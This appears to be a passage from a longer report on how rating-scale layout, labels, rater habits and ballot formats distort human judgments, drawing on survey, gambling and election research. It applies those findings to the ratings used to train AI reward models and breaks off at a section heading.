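Roger Tourangeau, Mick Couper and Frederick Conrad proposed in 2004 that people apply a few rules of thumb to the layout of a question, such as taking the middle option to be the typical one and expecting options to run in a logical order from the left or the top. In one experiment, five options ran from "far too much" to "far too little", followed by "don't know" and "no opinion". When all seven appeared as one list, the option in the visual middle was "too little", and answers to most questions shifted towards it. When a line or a space separated the last two options from the rest, the visual middle matched the middle of the scale, but more people said they didn't know or had no opinion.

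Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues (2021), in *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First*, repeated two of the 2004 experiments with 131 people while tracking their eye movements. As expected, options in an illogical order took more effort to read. But it remained unclear whether people looked to the visual middle of the scale or to the option with the middle wording, so the evidence for "middle means typical" is weaker than the evidence for "left and top means first".

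Better labels can remove some of these effects. Toepoel and Dillman (2008), in *Words, Numbers and Visual Heuristics in Web Surveys*, asked 1,541 members of a Dutch panel how satisfied they were with where they lived, on five-point scales. Some scales had words only at the two ends, and some of those had a wider gap before the last option. On the first question, the gap cut the share choosing the fourth option from 40.6% to 30.6% and raised the share choosing the fifth from 47.2% to 58.1%. People seem to have been drawn to the option that stood apart rather than to the visual middle. When every point had a label, or just a number, the gap made no significant difference on any question.

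Labels helped less when the options were out of order. Toepoel and Dillman showed some panel members the options in the order "totally disagree", "totally agree", "disagree", "agree", "neither disagree nor agree". Every option had its full label, so respondents could tell what each one meant by reading it. Yet in 18 of 20 comparisons the answers differed significantly from those on the normal scale. More people chose "disagree", which was now in the middle, and fewer chose "neither", which was now at the end. Full labels also did not cancel the effect of numbering a scale from −2 to 2 instead of from 1 to 5.

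A scale's colors and an item's position on the screen can also affect ratings. *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales* reports two experiments in which the ends of a scale were either shades of one color or two different colors. The researchers expected two colors to make the low end seem more extreme, and concluded that people use even incidental features to interpret a scale. Toepoel and Dillman found that color changed answers only when the points between the two ends had no labels. In *Up Means Good*, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2013) ran six experiments on topics from Congress to food and found that people gave slightly better ratings to things that appeared higher on the screen.

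A training objective uses only the option a rater chose, so it relies on the assumption that the same choice would mean the same thing on another screen. That assumption is safest when all the ratings come from one form. If a wide gap makes everyone a little more likely to click 5, every answer's reward rises somewhat, but the order of the answers probably stays the same. The assumption is riskier when a developer pools ratings from two vendors whose screens differ, or changes the screen halfway through a project and keeps the earlier data.

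### Habits that differ between people

A response style is a person's habit of using a scale the same way whatever they are judging. Some people favor the ends of the scale and others the middle. Many also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, as Krosnick and Alwin note in *Satisficing* (1987). If a form asks whether an answer "follows the instructions", a yes from someone with this habit is weaker evidence than a yes from someone without it.

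Raters who favor the ends or the middle of a scale distort ratings more than raters who are lenient or severe. Suppose two raters agree that one answer has a quality of 0.3 and another 0.7, on an inner scale from 0 to 1. The first rater's thresholds for ratings 2 to 5 are 0.4, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6, so the answers get a 1 and a 5. The second rater's thresholds are 0.05, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95, so both answers get a 3. Both raters average 3, so a developer who subtracts each rater's average to remove severity will still see a four-point gap from the first rater and no gap from the second.

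Comparisons don't fully solve this problem. A plain choice removes the difference between the two raters, because both would pick the better answer. But a graded comparison is also a scale with ends and a middle, so a rater who favors the ends will click "significantly better" more often than a colleague with the same opinions. *Llama 2*'s margins will train the reward model to leave wider gaps between rewards on that rater's comparisons.

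These habits vary between countries as well as between individuals. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) compared how secondary school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States used the same rating scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of the scale more often than the North Americans, and the American students chose the ends most often. However, the differences were too small to change the comparisons between the countries' average answers. A developer who hires raters in several countries should probably expect such differences, but can't assume they explain every gap in the scores, because people in different countries may also want different things from a chatbot. Having everyone rate the same short descriptions, known as anchoring vignettes, is one way to separate differences in scale use from differences in preference.

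### Answers that take little effort

Answering survey questions well takes effort, and most people have little reason to make it. Krosnick and Alwin use the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for settling on an answer that is good enough. They expected it to be more common when questions are hard, when respondents find careful thinking difficult, and towards the end of an interview.

The 1980 General Social Survey interviewed 1,468 American adults. A random third of them rated how important it is for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty, good manners and self-control, on a scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". All 13 qualities are good, so the quickest way to finish is to rate them all "extremely important". Almost 10% of this group gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. People with more education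 spread their ratings more widely (a correlation of 0.25).

Parents spread their ratings no more widely than people without children, which may mean that caring about a topic doesn't make raters more careful. Krosnick and Alwin had expected parents to spread their ratings more. They also admit that the measure is crude, because someone who thinks hard about all 13 qualities may conclude that a child needs every one of them.

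The usual losses don't distinguish a rater who weighs each item from one who clicks the same button all the way down the list. Regression treats equal scores from either rater as a judgment that two things are equally good. If a HelpSteer2 rater gives an answer a 4 for helpfulness and then repeats it for correctness and coherence without considering each one separately, those qualities will seem more closely related than they are.

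Some people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. A great many changed their answers from one interview to the next on whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Their 1956 answers matched those from 1958 and 1960 about equally well, whereas if they had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the closer match. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that a vague question could make people with real opinions change their answers in the same way.

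People without an opinion don't necessarily answer at random. If they did, their answers would cancel out in a large dataset, except that rewards would end up closer together than they should be. Krosnick and Alwin describe a study in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States, and whether Arab nations were really working for peace with Israel. When the questions didn't offer a "no opinion" option, people who trusted the Russian leaders tended strongly to trust the Arab nations too. When the questions offered that option and the researchers excluded everyone who chose it, the relationship fell to zero.

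The simplest explanation is that people who knew little about either conflict answered both questions from some general feeling about foreign countries. Krosnick and Alwin warn that nobody can be sure which version is more accurate, because "don't know" is also an easy way to avoid thinking. Still, the example contradicts the assumption that every click reports a preference about the thing on the screen. Meta and Nvidia gave their raters no tie button, and a rater who can't judge two medical answers may well pick the more confident one. If many raters do that, their votes will not cancel out, and the reward model will learn to like confidence. (Asking the same raters again is one way to find out how often they have no stable view of an AI's answers.)

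### Ratings and rankings of the same values

The other two thirds of the 1980 sample had to choose among the qualities, so they couldn't call everything extremely important. They picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. *The Measurement of Values for Children* compares the two formats, using answers from 973 parents. On average, the parents put the 13 qualities in nearly the same order in both formats, with honesty first, and the correlation between the two orders was 0.966.

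However, the two formats gave very different results for how individual parents' values relate to each other. In the 1980 rankings, as in earlier research with rankings, parents who valued self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgment, put less weight on conformity, such as obedience and neatness. In the ratings, parents who valued one also tended to value the other, with a correlation of 0.68. *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), by Alwin and Krosnick, draws the same contrast between a similar average order of values and different relationships among them.

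The explanation is probably that some parents rate everything highly and others don't, which makes the ratings of any two qualities rise and fall together. When Krosnick and Alwin modeled this tendency as a separate factor, the correlation between self-direction and conformity was −0.12. It fell as low as −0.47 as they removed the people whose ratings varied least. The link between education and valuing self-direction also grew, from 0.15 to 0.35 in absolute value. In a later paper, *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), they concluded that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

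That conclusion is a little premature. A ranking forces values into opposition, because a parent who moves obedience up the list must move something else down, even if they value everything on it. Removing people who rate everything alike also removes anyone who sincerely values both self-direction and conformity, which by itself tends to lower the correlation. The evidence is also mixed on which format better predicts other things. Background characteristics such as education and income explained 44% of the variation in the parents' rankings and only 27% in their ratings, but *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an earlier study of a different set of values in which ratings predicted slightly better. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) argues that ratings are more valid.

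The high correlation between the average orders suggests that if enough people score the same answers, the averages will put the answers in much the same order as rankings would. But most answers in reward models' training data get only a few ratings, so an answer's average score can depend as much on whether a rater scores everything high as on how good the answer is. The experiment also undermines the assumption that a score depends only on the answer, since part of it reflects how the person scores everything.

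### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that people who would rather play the safer of two bets often ask for more money to give up the riskier one. This is inconsistent, because someone who prefers the safe bet should also want more money for giving it up. For example, a safe bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a risky bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

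They had 173 male students choose between two imaginary bets in each of several such pairs. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell a ticket to play for. In the six pairs that the paper analyzes, students chose the safe bet 51% of the time. After 83% of those choices, the student priced the risky bet higher. Students who chose the risky bet later priced the safe one higher only 6% of the time.

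Carelessness doesn't explain this result. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled each student as having one true preference and sometimes reporting it wrongly, and no error rate could reproduce the data. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because the students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When students chose the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't. So a strong preference in a graded comparison didn't guarantee that the same person's prices would agree with it.

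Real money didn't get rid of the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 more students make every choice and name every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then play the bets for cash. One student chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the risky bet at 500, 650 and then 550. The experimenter interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed. Two refused to change any answer, even when the experimenter explained how someone could use their answers to keep taking points from them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reported the same kind of reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

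Their explanation is that people start with the dollars they could win, because a price is also in dollars, and then adjust downwards for the chance of losing, usually by too little. When people compare two bets side by side, they have no such starting point, and the odds matter more. The results also differed between two kinds of price. When another 66 students named the highest price they would pay for each of a larger set of bets, instead of the lowest price they would accept, 51% of their safe choices were followed by a reversal.

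This contradicts the assumption that a score and a choice measure the same inner quantity, so that a developer can convert one into the other. But it is weaker evidence about 1-to-7 ratings than it may seem. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the odds, as choices did, and that only prices differed. The more general idea that carries over to ratings is that people give extra weight to whatever is easiest to express in the form of the response. For example, a rater who has to score correctness from 0 to 4 can easily arrive at a number by counting errors, and one dangerous error may then lower an answer's score less than three trivial ones.

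### Scales that work anyway

Survey researchers still consider ratings useful despite these findings. Schwarz and colleagues, whose experiments raised many of the doubts, begin their paper by noting that people use rating scales consistently, even over the telephone. They add that scales with about seven points tend to be the most reliable, and that labeling every point makes them more so. But reliability only shows that people answer the same way each time, so someone who always saves the top score for a masterpiece is perfectly reliable, even if other raters give it more freely.

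Happiness surveys usually ask people to choose from a few categories, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". The answers show how many people are in each category, but not how far apart the categories are or how happy the people within each one are. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that these answers are almost never enough to tell which of two groups is happier on average.

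Suppose that happiness h in two groups follows a bell curve. Group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Group A looks happier. But if everyone's real happiness is e^h instead of h, then everyone stays in the same order and gives the same answer to the survey. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^h is

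e^(μ + σ²/2)

which gives about 4.5 for group A and 4.6 for group B. Now group B is happier, because stretching the top of the scale favors the group with more very happy people. Bond and Lang took nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in each with a transformation of this kind. They also tested whether different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way, and the tests consistently rejected it.

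The argument applies directly to scores for AI answers. It goes further than the example with means of 3.5 and 3 because it allows for differences within each category as well as between them. Its weakness is how much one has to stretch the scale. If real happiness is e^h, going from 2 to 3 on the original scale adds about 20 times as much happiness as going from −1 to 0, and few people would describe their own ups and downs that way.

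In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared people's ratings of their feelings with what they did later, using about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in three countries over time. People who gave lower scores for their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighborhood were more likely to leave it later, and low scores for health were followed by more hospital visits. A single rating of feelings predicted these actions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person. The relationship was close to a straight line, so each step down the scale went with a similar increase in the chance of leaving.

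A straight line between ratings and the chance of leaving doesn't prove that the steps on the scale are equal. If people put up with mild unhappiness and leave only when they are miserable, equal steps in the chance of leaving would come from unequal steps in feeling. But for a scale as stretched as e^h to produce nearly straight lines, people's decisions would have to depend on their feelings in just the way that cancels out the stretching, for jobs, partners and homes alike. Bond and Lang are right that ratings alone can't show whether the steps are equal, but Kaiser and Oswald show that what people do next can make some readings of the scale much more believable than others. Developers rarely have such evidence about their raters, who judge an answer to someone else's question and never have to act on it.

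### Paid raters and written guidelines

None of these experiments used professional raters of AI answers, so how far the results apply to them is a matter of judgment. Raters have some clear advantages over the survey respondents. They judge a text in front of them rather than summing up a whole life or a foreign conflict from memory. They see hundreds of answers on the same scale, so they learn what a bad one looks like. Their guidelines can also help them interpret the scale, as full labels did for Toepoel and Dillman's respondents.

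Guidelines help mainly with the first of the four steps, by telling raters what "helpful" should cover. They are less likely to change a rater's habit of favoring the middle or the ends of the scale, unless they describe each point concretely enough to leave little room for habit. Even then, the way the scale appears on screen can affect ratings. The Dutch panel members had full labels in front of them and still answered differently when the order or the numbers changed. A rater who is relying on memory of long guidelines read last week has less guidance than they did.

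Raters' working conditions also encourage satisficing more than most surveys do. An interview in someone's home lasts perhaps an hour and happens once, while raters compare long answers day after day, often on subjects they know little about. They probably pay less attention to the thousandth pair than to the tenth. Developers try to catch careless raters by checking how well they agree with their colleagues, but that check can miss a rater who gives every answer the middle score without reading it. HelpSteer2 allowed gaps of up to two points on its 0-to-4 scale, and a score of 2 is never more than two points from any other score.

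## Evidence from elections on how ballot formats are read and misread

Voters express their opinions as marks on a ballot. Officials decide in advance how to count each mark and apply that rule to every ballot, whatever the voter meant. Similarly, a training objective treats every click on "slightly better" alike. Elections are useful evidence because researchers can sometimes compare how similar voters filled in two different ballot forms in the same race.

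Some mistakes are visible on the ballot. If a voter marks two candidates for one office, officials can see the mistake, even if they can't tell which candidate the voter wanted. Other mistakes produce a valid vote for a candidate the voter did not want. Officials can't detect these from individual ballots, so they count them like any other vote. This second kind corresponds to a mismatch in training data, where the rater and the reward model interpret the same rating differently.

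### Valid votes for the wrong candidate

In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Palm Beach County used a new layout for that election, soon called the butterfly ballot. The candidates' names ran down two facing pages, with one column of punch holes between them. The first hole was for Bush, at the top of the left page; the second was for Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party, at the top of the right page; and the third was for Al Gore, second on the left. Anyone who read only the left page would see Bush and then Gore, and might punch the second hole to vote for Gore.

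Wand, Shotts and colleagues, in *The Butterfly Did It*, estimated how many people did this. They used earlier election results and census data to predict that Buchanan would get 438 votes in the county. He got 3,411, which is 2,973 more, and none of the other 3,053 American counties in their main analysis had a more anomalous excess. That alone doesn't prove that the ballot was the cause, but the county's absentee voters used an ordinary ballot, so their votes can be compared with those cast on election day. Buchanan got 0.22% of absentee votes and 0.85% of election-day votes. At the absentee rate, he would have had 854 election-day votes instead of 3,310, a difference of 2,456. People choose to vote absentee, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but no other county in Florida had a significant gap of this kind.

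They also had records of individual ballots, which showed how each voter had voted in other contests. Among people who chose the Democrat for the Senate, about 10 in 1,000 voted for Buchanan on the butterfly ballot and fewer than 2 in 1,000 on the absentee ballot. Across the county, that difference amounts to about 2,300 mistaken votes, at least 2,000 of which would have gone to Gore. People who chose the Reform candidate for the Senate were no more likely to vote for Buchanan on the butterfly ballot than on the absentee ballot.

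Even the lowest of these estimates is almost four times Bush's margin. They all rely on comparisons, because a ballot punched for Buchanan looks the same whether or not the voter meant it. Testing a reward model on held-back ratings can't reveal this kind of error either, because raters who misread the form will have misread it for those ratings too. If one of Anthropic's raters mixed up whether to choose the better answer or the more harmful one, their clicks would still have been valid but would have had the opposite meaning.

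### Mistakes that officials can see

Even when officials can see a mistake on a ballot, they have to interpret it. After the 2000 election, the *Miami Herald* inspected 111,261 Florida ballots with more than one vote for president and 64,826 on which the count had found no vote. Wand and colleagues quote its results under four standards for deciding when a faint or partial mark was a vote. Gore would have won under two of the standards, by 332 and 242 votes, and Bush under the other two, by 407 and 152.

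Ranked-choice voting allows more kinds of mistakes. Voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer that candidate's ballots to each voter's next choice. A voter can give two candidates the same rank, skip a rank, or give one candidate several ranks. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley found that nearly 1 in 20 voters in a typical ranked-choice race make at least one such mistake, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. Officials reject only 0.35% of ballots in the first round and 0.53% by the last, so roughly nine in ten ballots with mistakes still count in the final round.

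Officials need a rule about what the voter meant to count these ballots, and *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) describes how the rules differ between American jurisdictions. If a voter ranks A first, leaves second place blank and ranks B third, officials could assume the gap was a slip and move B up to second, or they could stop counting the ballot once A is eliminated. A voter who ranks A first, second and third may want nobody but A, or may believe that repeating the name gives A extra support. Developers make the same kind of decision when they drop a tie or count it as half a vote for each answer.

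These error rates don't show that ranking is a bad format. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy argues in *Deficiencies in recent research on ranked choice voting ballot error rates* that critics should compare ranked and single-choice ballots more carefully and weigh any extra errors against the votes that ranking makes more useful. In an online experiment, 6,000 Americans voted in mock presidential primaries using two of three formats: a single mark, a ranking or grades. Bartola concludes from the results, in *Ranked Choice Voting Reduces Ballot Errors and Inequities, New Study Shows*, that ranking may lead to fewer voided ballots than a single mark. Bartola writes for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, but the result is plausible because a voter who makes a mistake lower in a ranking has usually still marked a clear first choice.

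Some groups of voters make more mistakes on ballots than others. *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* notes that when New York City first used ranked ballots in its primaries, in 2021, officials voided more ballots for double marks in districts with lower incomes and less education. A developer who discards ratings that contradict each other may likewise discard more from some groups of raters than from others, leaving data that overrepresents the people who found the form easy.

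In Scotland's 2007 elections, officials rejected a smaller share of ranked ballots than of ballots that asked only for crosses. Voters for the Scottish Parliament had one vote for a regional party list and one for a local representative. The two lists had been on separate papers, but in 2007 they appeared side by side on one sheet, under the heading "You have two votes". Officials rejected about 146,000 of these votes, 2.9% of the regional ones and 4.1% of the local ones, compared with less than 1% four years earlier. In the council elections on the same day, where Scots ranked candidates for the first time, officials rejected 1.8% of ballots. An official review led by Ron Gould put most of the blame on the combined sheet. Some voters put both crosses in the same column. Others may have thought the columns were for a first and a second choice and put one cross in each, which officials would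 have counted as two valid votes.

The order of the names also influences valid votes. California draws letters at random to decide that order, so Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai could treat its elections from 1978 to 2002 as an experiment. In their 2008 paper, they found that major-party candidates got no detectable benefit from being listed first in general elections. In primaries, where party labels can't help voters choose, major-party candidates usually gained between one and three percentage points, and in nonpartisan contests candidates gained about three. Being listed first seems to matter most when voters have little else to go on. Randomizing the order is fair to the candidates on average, as it is to two answers on a rater's screen, but the votes gained from being listed first still don't reflect voters' opinions of the candidates.

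### Grading candidates in France

Evaluative voting is the closest parallel to rating AI answers. Voters grade the candidates, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If every voter grades every candidate, the winner also has the highest mean grade, so the method depends on the same assumptions as a reward model trained by regression, namely that the steps between grades are equal and that everyone uses the same thresholds for each grade.

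At the French presidential election of April 2012, researchers invited 4,319 people who had just voted to vote again under other rules, and 2,340 agreed. In Saint-Étienne they graded the ten candidates 0, 1 or 2, and in Louvigny, near Caen, they used −1, 0 or 1. Both scales have three steps, so adding 1 to every Louvigny grade should make them equivalent. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports that, after this adjustment, the average grade was 0.82 in Louvigny and 0.56 in Saint-Étienne. The far-right candidate Marine Le Pen ranked fifth in Saint-Étienne and eighth in Louvigny, although her average hardly differed (0.67 and 0.66), because three minor candidates had higher averages in Louvigny and overtook her there.

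This comparison has two problems. Officials running the experiment counted a blank as 0, which was the lowest grade in Saint-Étienne but the middle one in Louvigny, so little-known candidates gained there when voters skipped them. The voters also lived in different cities. Baujard and colleagues corrected for this by weighting ballots to match the national result. Each declared Le Pen voter in Louvigny then counted as 3.62 people, so her results there depend on relatively few ballots.

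Blanks are only part of the explanation. All the participants had also marked which candidates they approved of. On the scale with a negative grade, 73% gave the top grade to every candidate they approved of. On the other scale, 53% gave at least one approved candidate only the middle grade. So for many voters, the middle grade could express support when it was a 1, but not when it was a 0.

A developer may not be able to correct such a shift by changing the numbers afterwards. Baujard and colleagues tried raising the value of the top grade on the −1, 0, 1 scale, but no value reproduced the order from the other scale. Le Pen moved back above the minor candidates only when the top grade was worth at least 7.5, and by then the centrist François Bayrou, who was second on both original scales, had fallen to fourth.

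### The same test with random ballots

Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, fixed both problems at the 2017 election. They handed out different ballots at random within the same polling stations, and they told voters that a blank would count as the lowest grade on every scale. In Strasbourg, 1,016 people each used one of four scales. The table shows average grades for some candidates, after adding 1 to every grade on the scales that included a negative grade.

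| Candidate | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Benoît Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Emmanuel Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| François Asselineau | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Jacques Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Asselineau and Cheminade, whom few voters knew, did much better on the scales with a negative grade. Le Pen's average did not change significantly, but she dropped to last place on both. On the three-step scales, the winner changed from Mélenchon to Hamon, but each group had only about 250 people and the leads were small. The results show that similar people with different, randomly chosen ballots graded the same candidates differently. They don't show who would have won the election in France, because the participants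 were volunteers in a left-leaning sample.

The change came mostly from how people graded candidates they did not approve of. Le Pen's opponents nearly always gave her the lowest grade, whether it was a 0 or a −1. But many voters who would have given an obscure candidate a 0 on the ordinary scale still gave a 0 when they could give a −1. It seems they didn't want to support these candidates but saw no reason to punish them.

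The same effect could reverse the ranking of two AI answers. Suppose three of ten raters love answer A and seven reject it, while all ten have no view of answer B because they don't know the subject. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, A gets six points, and B gets none if the raters see no reason to award any. On a scale of −1, 0 and 1, A gets −4 and B gets 0. B now has the higher mean, although the raters' opinions of the two answers haven't changed.

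The survey experiments suggested that negative numbers shift answers by an amount that depends on the topic, and an Austrian experiment found that the shift can also depend on who is rating whom. Harfst, Bol and Laslier (2021), in *Designing Preference Voting*, asked a nationally representative online sample to give points to real candidates. When voters could give up to two points, men were more likely to give female candidates zero, which helped the male candidates. This pattern disappeared when voters could also take points away, apparently because men were reluctant to take points from women. A developer comparing the two sets of scores might conclude that one group of raters was biased and the other was not, when only the form had changed.

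### Longer scales and unused grades

The number of grades on the scale affected how people voted less than whether the scale included negative grades. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, near Caen, 661 people in the 2017 experiment graded candidates either from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5. If voters spread their opinions evenly over whatever scale they are given, the share of grades in the top half should stay the same, and it did for nearly every candidate. Macron got a grade in the top half from 47.7% of voters on the shorter scale and 50.8% on the longer one, and 48.4% of all participants approved of him.

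Within each half, people used the scale in different ways. Baujard and colleagues describe two ways an honest voter could choose grades. The voter could give the best candidate on the ballot the top grade and the worst the bottom grade, then fit the others in between, or could compare every candidate with an imaginary perfect one and an imaginary terrible one. Suppose a voter thinks three candidates deserve 20, 60 and 80 out of 100. On a scale from 0 to 5, the first method gives them 0, 3 and 5 after rounding, and the second gives them 1, 3 and 4. The gap between best and worst is 5 points with the first method and 3 with the second, even though the voter's opinions are the same.

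Many people seem to have judged their favorite against an absolute standard. On the 0 to 3 scale, 84% of voters used the full range, but only 65% did on the 0 to 5 scale, mainly because the rest gave nobody the top grade. Voters who didn't use the full range had less influence on the result. Baujard and colleagues consider this a fault of long scales, since every vote should count equally. In a reward model's training data, a rater with a high standard for a 5 likewise contributes smaller gaps between answers than one who gives a 5 to the better of any two. OpenAI's label "1 = worst, 7 = best" fits both ways of grading, because "best" could mean the best answer on the screen or the best answer imaginable.

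Very long scales can also carry meanings from other settings. In Strasbourg in 2012, people graded candidates from 0 to 20, the scale that French schools use, where 10 is often the pass mark. Two thirds of all grades were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, so voters rarely used most of the other grades. On 8.9% of these ballots, the voter graded a candidate they had not approved above one they had, compared with less than 4% of ballots with three-step scales. Yet when Baujard and colleagues merged the 21 grades into three equal bands, the overall distribution was almost the same as on the 0, 1, 2 scale.

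Blanks also need a fixed meaning. *Dataset Description*, by Lebon, Baujard and colleagues, covers an online survey conducted before the 2022 election. In it, 1,002 people graded candidates from −1 to 4, with no explanation of the numbers, and another 970 chose from six phrases running from "to reject" to "excellent". A blank counted as the lowest grade in both groups. Both groups also gave their sincere opinion of each candidate from 0 to 20, and the researchers treat a blank on that scale as no opinion. So if someone skipped the same candidate both times, the researchers would record the lowest grade on one form and a missing answer on the other.

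### How far raters resemble voters

Raters use the same screen every day and can ask what a button means, while voters fill in an unfamiliar form once every few years with no training. Rating software can also prevent a rater from ranking two items first. We can therefore learn little about professional rating from the visible mistakes in ranked-choice elections and in Scotland. A mistake like the one in Palm Beach is also less likely to last among raters, because a rater would probably notice it. But a rater who misreads a new screen may make hundreds of wrong choices before anyone notices, compared with a single wrong vote for a voter who misreads a ballot.

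Voters also differ from raters in having a candidate to elect, and a voter who wants to influence the result should give only the highest and lowest grades. Few of the French voters did this. Ballots with nothing but extreme grades made up 11.7% of those on the 0-to-3 scale and 4.5% of those on the 0-to-5 scale. The grades had no effect on who became president, and Baujard and colleagues expect that voters would be more strategic in a real election once parties had explained the advantage. This limits what the experiment shows about elections but makes it more relevant to raters, who also grade without deciding a winner.

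The leniency towards obscure candidates may not fully carry over to raters. Voters could spare Cheminade a −1 because they knew he had no chance of winning, and many had barely heard of such candidates. Raters have the answer in front of them, so they are in a similar position only when they can't judge its content. Guidelines could tell them to skip such answers instead of choosing a 0, and could define what a negative grade means, which nobody did for the French voters.

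The unused top grades are harder to dismiss. About a third of voters with six grades to choose from did not use the highest, even though this reduced their influence. Raters lose nothing by withholding 5s, and practice may only make them do so more consistently.

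## Experiments that compare rating formats on the same AI outputs

Surveys and elections give only indirect evidence of how raters behave, so some researchers have had people judge the same AI answers in two formats. In an early experiment, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of that year. They hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Thirteen workers scored the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen compared the answers in each pair and chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and Bansal and colleagues combined the judgments of three. They then converted the scores into verdicts, so a 5 for one answer and a 4 for the other counted as a win for the first.

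The two formats gave the same verdict on 40.6% of the pairs. This is how all 500 divide up:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores favor first | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores favor second | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats favored different answers in 14.2% of all pairs. In another 45.0%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Bansal and colleagues combine these groups when they write that about 60% of such data can yield contradictory preferences, but "contradictory" fits only the first group, about a quarter of those cases. A tie in one format can be consistent with a winner in the other, because a rater can think one answer is a little better and still give both a 6. Such ties were likely here, since about 80% of the answers scored above 4 and many got a 7.

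The agreement is still low. If the verdicts from the two formats had nothing to do with each other, they would match on about 33% of pairs, given how often each format produced each verdict:

0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33

Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of the pairs. The two winners differed in about a third of those pairs, compared with the half expected by chance.

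### How much of the disagreement comes from the format

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one group of people scored the answers and another compared them, so some of the disagreement between the scores and the comparisons is ordinary disagreement between raters. Having a second group repeat one of the formats would have shown how much, but the experiment didn't include this.

The study also compared the combined verdict of three raters with that of a fourth, all using the comparison format, and gave half a point when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, agreement between the comparison and scoring formats was 63.1%, which is the 40.6% of cases where they matched plus half of the 45.0% where only one gave a tie. Agreement was therefore no lower between the two formats than between raters using the same format.

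This comparison makes the formats look slightly too consistent with each other, because one rater's verdict is noisier than a panel's. If 70% of raters prefer one answer in each pair and nobody calls a tie, a majority of three raters picks the more popular answer 78% of the time. That majority agrees with a fourth rater on 61% of pairs, close to the figure that Bansal and colleagues measured. Two separate panels of three using the same format agree on 66% of pairs and pick opposite winners in the other 34%. Scores and comparisons also picked opposite winners in 34% of the pairs where both named a winner. The data are therefore consistent with the format having no effect on which answer wins, though they don't rule out an effect.

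Bansal and colleagues checked their result by selecting three of the four raters several times, and it varied little between selections (a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points). But any two selections share at least two raters, so this check can't replace a test with new raters.

A smaller test in the paper's appendix also suggests that the response scale isn't the main cause. There the two answers appeared side by side and each got a score from 1 to 7. When Bansal and colleagues compared these scores with the ones given to each answer alone, the verdicts disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, almost as often as scores and choices had. The scale was the same both times. Either seeing the two answers together changes the judgment, or most of the disagreement is noise that would appear in any repeat. (The appendix doesn't state whether people or a language model gave the side-by-side scores.)

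The paper's explanation is that raters attend to different qualities in each format. This is reasonable and resembles what Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets, but the evidence is thin. According to the paper's summary, people favored denser answers when scoring and cared more about accuracy when comparing. But in an example the paper discusses, the raters who compared answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while the raters who scored answers marked the denser one down. Different people used each format, so both results could reflect differences in taste.

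### Testing models in the format that trained them

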